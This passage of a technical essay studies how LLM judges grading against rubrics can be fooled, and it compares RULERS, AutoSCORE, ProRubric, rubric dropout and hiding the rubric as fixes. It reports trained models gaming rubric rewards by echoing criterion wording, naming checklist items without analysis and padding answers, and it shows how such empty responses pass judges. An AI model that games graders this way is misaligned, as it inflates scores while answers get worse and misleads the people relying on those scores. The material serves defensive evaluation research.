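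Little direct evidence supports the sentence telling the judge what earns no credit. A similar instruction greatly lowered the scores of responses that praised themselves, but nobody seems to have tested one aimed at restated criteria. The sentence should also tell the judge to ignore restated criteria rather than penalise them, because a good response may use a criterion's words as a heading and then supply the substance.

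Naming the facts in a rubric makes it share more words with good answers. The response about two small trials shared no content words with the old criterion and shares several with the new ones. That overlap is deserved, but the rubric now contains part of the answer, so it matters more who can read it.

### Criteria about what to avoid

Rubricon's prompts give mixed advice on negative criteria. The check flags them because a response that says nothing passes them automatically, but the general writing guide recommends criteria that begin "Does not" when they target a specific, likely mistake, such as giving a particular wrong pair of coordinates. The check reduces this conflict by allowing negative criteria for necessary safety rules and for common misconceptions that are hard to test any other way.

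Some negative criteria are probably worth adding, because a rubric that only rewards additions never rewards a model for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote longer and less accurate answers after training on rubrics that mostly checked whether certain content was present. Rules against self-praise also seemed to help in *AdvancedIF*.

Whether an empty response benefits depends partly on the arithmetic. Suppose the desirable items in a rubric have a total weight of 8 and one fault has a weight of 2. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula awards points for avoiding the fault, so an empty response scores 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Tkachenko and colleagues give a formula that subtracts points when the fault is present and divides by the positive weights only:

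score = (weight of desirable items met − weight of faults present) ÷ total weight of desirable items

An empty response then scores 0 ÷ 8 = 0, and a response with every desirable item and no fault scores 1 under either formula. Subtracting points therefore lets a rubric keep negative criteria without the main objection to them.

A judge that relies on matching words could also score a good response too low when applying negative criteria. For example, if a criterion deducts points for recommending antibiotics, the judge might penalise a response that warns against them. Testers should include answers that mention an error in order to reject it.

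### Quotations as evidence

A judge prompt can require the judge to quote the part of the response that meets a criterion before it gives a verdict. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built this into a system called RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, and the system uses the same checklist for every response.
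2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supplies quotations. A program checks that each quotation really occurs in the sentence the judge cites.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

The table shows how closely the scores from GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. "Direct" means the judge read the rubric and gave one score.

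| Texts | Direct | Direct, converted to human scale | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Text generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

RULERS did much better than direct scoring, but the quotations account for only 0.02 to 0.05 of the difference. The standard errors for the version without quotations are 0.02 to 0.04, so each gain could be chance, although all four are in the same direction. Converting scores to the human scale accounts for more of the difference, but if the human markers gave credit for vocabulary, fitting the system to their scores could preserve that credit.

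Quotations make errors easier to find, since a person can read a quoted sentence much faster than a whole response. But they also require more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). RULERS used between 2.2 and 3.8 times as many tokens as direct scoring.

An echoed phrase can still satisfy the requirement. For the original criterion about the limits of the evidence, a judge could quote "Having acknowledged the limits of the evidence" from the empty response. The program would accept the quotation because it checks only that the words appear in the cited sentence, not whether they support the verdict.

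The prompt should therefore specify what kind of quotation is needed, such as the words that state the particular weakness in the case of the rewritten criterion. A program could also flag any quotation whose content words nearly all come from the criterion, as "acknowledged", "limits" and "evidence" do in the empty response. This would work poorly for criteria that state a fact, because a correct answer will repeat the fact. A flag should therefore prompt a second look, not an automatic failure. Absence criteria need different treatment, because there is nothing to quote when a response has avoided a fault.

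In the same paper, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of each rubric and, separately, paraphrased it. They report that RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable, while methods that depend more directly on the original rubric tended to vary more. Individual scores could still have changed, and they did not reword the responses to match the rubrics. The fixed checklist could reduce word overlap when a writer copies the original rubric, because the judge may not see that wording. But the model that writes the checklist is instructed to stay faithful to the rubric, so the checklist probably keeps many of the same words.

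### Extracting the relevant parts first

*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, splits scoring between two calls to a language model. The first extracts the parts of a student's answer that matter to the rubric and puts them in a structured record. The second reads the record, the original answer and the rubric, and gives a score.

In their example, students must say which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. The rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion with two improvements and 2 points for a conclusion with one. The student concludes that sample B stretched most and suggests two improvements, stating the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The record contains the conclusion but only the suggestion about weight, and the system gives 2 points.

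A teacher might count both suggestions and give 3. Extraction makes this disagreement easy to see, because the record shows what the system counted. It also helps with empty claims, since a field for improvements should stay empty if the student writes only "I have suggested two improvements". However, the second call still reads the original answer, so borrowed wording can affect the score. A developer could remove the original answer from that call, but then nothing could correct a poor extraction.

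Wang and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 school answers and report that it mostly improved agreement with human markers, especially with smaller models and complex rubrics. Hong and colleagues tested it on four datasets with four judge models, and it agreed with human scores better than direct scoring did in only 4 of the 16 combinations. CheckEval, which turns criteria into a list of simple questions, did better than direct scoring in 9. Two of the four datasets contained summaries or text generated from data, whereas AutoSCORE was designed for school answers. Neither method had the conversion to human scores that helped RULERS.

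These results are a good reason to begin with a simple judge. Extra steps cost more and can introduce errors, and direct scoring is sometimes just as good. A more elaborate method is worth using if it gives words-only answers lower scores in the previous section's tests without rejecting good answers. Neither paper includes such a test.

### Averaging over different wordings

Another option is to word the rubric in several ways, grade each response with every version and average the scores. If a response gains 0.3 points when its words match the rubric's, and only one of four versions uses those words, the average gain falls to 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075. Grading with four versions instead of one makes the judge cost four times as much to run.

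Averaging over rubric wordings should also reduce the shifts in score that Roy and colleagues found when they paraphrased rubrics. Xu and colleagues averaged over different orders of the score descriptions, but reordering doesn't change overlap. Neither group tested whether averaging over wordings reduces the inflation caused by overlap.

Using four versions of a criterion would not help with every cause of inflated scores. A judge that checks only the topic will give credit under all four, because they share a topic. If the criterion asks a response to "acknowledge" or "note" limits, a bare acknowledgement will also satisfy all four versions. In that case, rewriting the criterion takes less effort and is more likely to work.

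### Grouping criteria that belong together

When a program adds up separate verdicts, a response can compensate for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a method called ProRubric, which sorts a checklist into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it:

group verdict = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

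Each q is 1 if the response complies with that criterion and 0 otherwise, so one failure makes the product 0. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the group whatever else it contains, such as delaying urgent care.

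Grouping changes how much reward a model gets for meeting one more criterion. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first three. If a program added up the verdicts, learning to meet the fourth would earn 25% of the group's weight. With grouping, it earns an average of 0.5³ = 12.5%, because the model gets credit only when it meets all four. If the chance of meeting each of the first three is 90%, it earns about 73%. The reward therefore favours completing a nearly complete group over meeting isolated criteria in several groups.

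Before training any model, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes in points, where 100 is the full reward.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
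| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised all three rewards by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. The 7.3-point gain from naming an item is much harder to dismiss. Because the item came from the checklist, the edit almost certainly added words from the rubric without adding analysis. Grouping removed the gain, which is the best available evidence that a change in scoring can reduce something very close to overlap inflation.

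The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not count shared words or name the same item in different words. The criteria may also have required only a mention, in which case the judge was right to give credit. Naming only the topic earned nothing, which suggests this judge was not simply checking topics. The effect also depended on the subject. In science, where criteria required derivations and other verifiable work, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases.

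The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's case-specific criteria and appropriateness with separate physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
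| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, but every trained model remained well below the untrained one. ProRubric's responses were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because extra material could earn points from other groups. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 (last row) worked as well as ProRubric in medicine and needed no rewriting, although it recovered much less in science. The failure clauses added 2.3 points of appropriateness, which is within the variation between training runs.

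Grouping gives a response that meets three criteria out of four the same credit as one that meets none. When the researchers put all the criteria in a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses compared during training had identical rewards within the set, so the model could learn nothing from them.

The method also seems to conflict with the usual advice, found in Rubricon's guide, to split any criterion that contains "and". But the guide makes an exception for things that are useful only together, such as a latitude and a longitude. The same exception can apply to "names the drug interaction" and "explains what the patient should do about it". If these were separate criteria, a response could earn credit just for naming the interaction. If naming something has no value without the explanation, the two belong in one criterion.

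### Dropping criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* changes which of a rubric's criteria count, without rewording them. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It removes the same criteria for every response to a given prompt, so the comparison between responses stays fair. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

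The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the models on benchmarks that were not used in training. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters). "Late" is the average score over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Science: best | Science: late |
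|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after each model's best point. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than late training with dropout did, though choosing the best of many measurements slightly overstates a model's quality. Finding that point requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford those checks. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

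Two criteria in a rubric often test for the same thing, so dropping one may leave the other in place. In the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, for instance, one criterion requires the phrase "ligament laxity" and another requires an explanation based on it. A variation called block dropout groups criteria with similar text and drops them together. At a dropout rate of 50%, it removes both criteria half the time, whereas independent dropout removes both only a quarter of the time.

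Block dropout reportedly improves late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is unreliable because the researchers ran that comparison twice, and block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair. Two runs of ordinary dropout with the same settings differed by 3.1 points. Nearly all the other results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Neither version of dropout specifically targets borrowed wording. An echoed phrase still earns credit whenever its criterion remains, and a phrase that suits many criteria will earn some credit at almost every step. In medicine, even with half of the criteria dropped, the stronger judge still rejected over a third of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited, if overclaims are counted as a share of all criteria. Dropout looks reasonable to use alongside better criteria, but not in place of them.

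A more direct approach is to repair the rubric before training. *RubricArmor* does this using responses that satisfy the rubric but fail the task, and Rubricon repeatedly adds and prunes criteria for a similar purpose. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.0315 higher on held-out HealthBench prompts than the same model trained on rubrics from a rival automatic method (95% interval 0.0207 to 0.0427; maximum score 1). This compares two complete methods, so it does not show how much the repairs contributed or whether they reduced overlap.

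### Separating the rubric from the response

The simplest way to prevent copying is to keep the rubric out of the system that writes the responses, including its prompt, training data and any documents it can search. This is easy for a private benchmark but difficult once the rubric has been published. It matters most for criteria that state the answer.

When one model family writes both the rubric and the responses, the two can overlap by accident. Using a different author for the rubric should reduce this. Rubricon's main experiments had GPT-5.1 write rubrics with sample responses from the same model as input, then ranked responses from several families, including two from GPT-5.2. Average agreement with expert rubrics was good compared with other methods, but an average could hide a small advantage for the GPT models.

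*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a limited check of authorship. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had both rewritten the criteria into groups and judged the final responses. When a model from another family rewrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points. This suggests that the choice of model for the rewriting mattered little, but both models started from the same criteria, and the model in training came from a third family. The check does not test what happens when the same model writes both the rubric and the response.

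Grading without the rubric can reveal problems that the rubric hides. In the same study, two judges compared responses from the untrained model with those from a model trained on added-up criteria, without seeing the rubric and reading each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
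|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model even though training had raised the rubric score, which is a clear warning that the score may be inflated. In science, the judges reached nearly opposite conclusions, so a developer who used only one could have been confident in the wrong result. Grades given without the rubric are most useful for detecting possible problems, with at least two judges grading and people reading the cases where those grades conflict with the rubric score. Grading this way removes any credit for matching the rubric's words, but judges may still give higher grades for technical vocabulary or length.

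Hiding the rubric also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues cite education research that links rubrics to clearer expectations, better self-assessment and more independent learning. A student who doesn't know the criteria may lose marks for misunderstanding the task, and hiding them can seem unfair. A language model can also fail a criterion because the prompt never mentioned it.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard and withhold the answer key. Students or models can know that they must identify a specific weakness in the evidence and explain an alternative cause. They don't need to know that the expected weakness is the small number of trials. If the judge checks for that weakness, a response that only echoes the published standard gains nothing.
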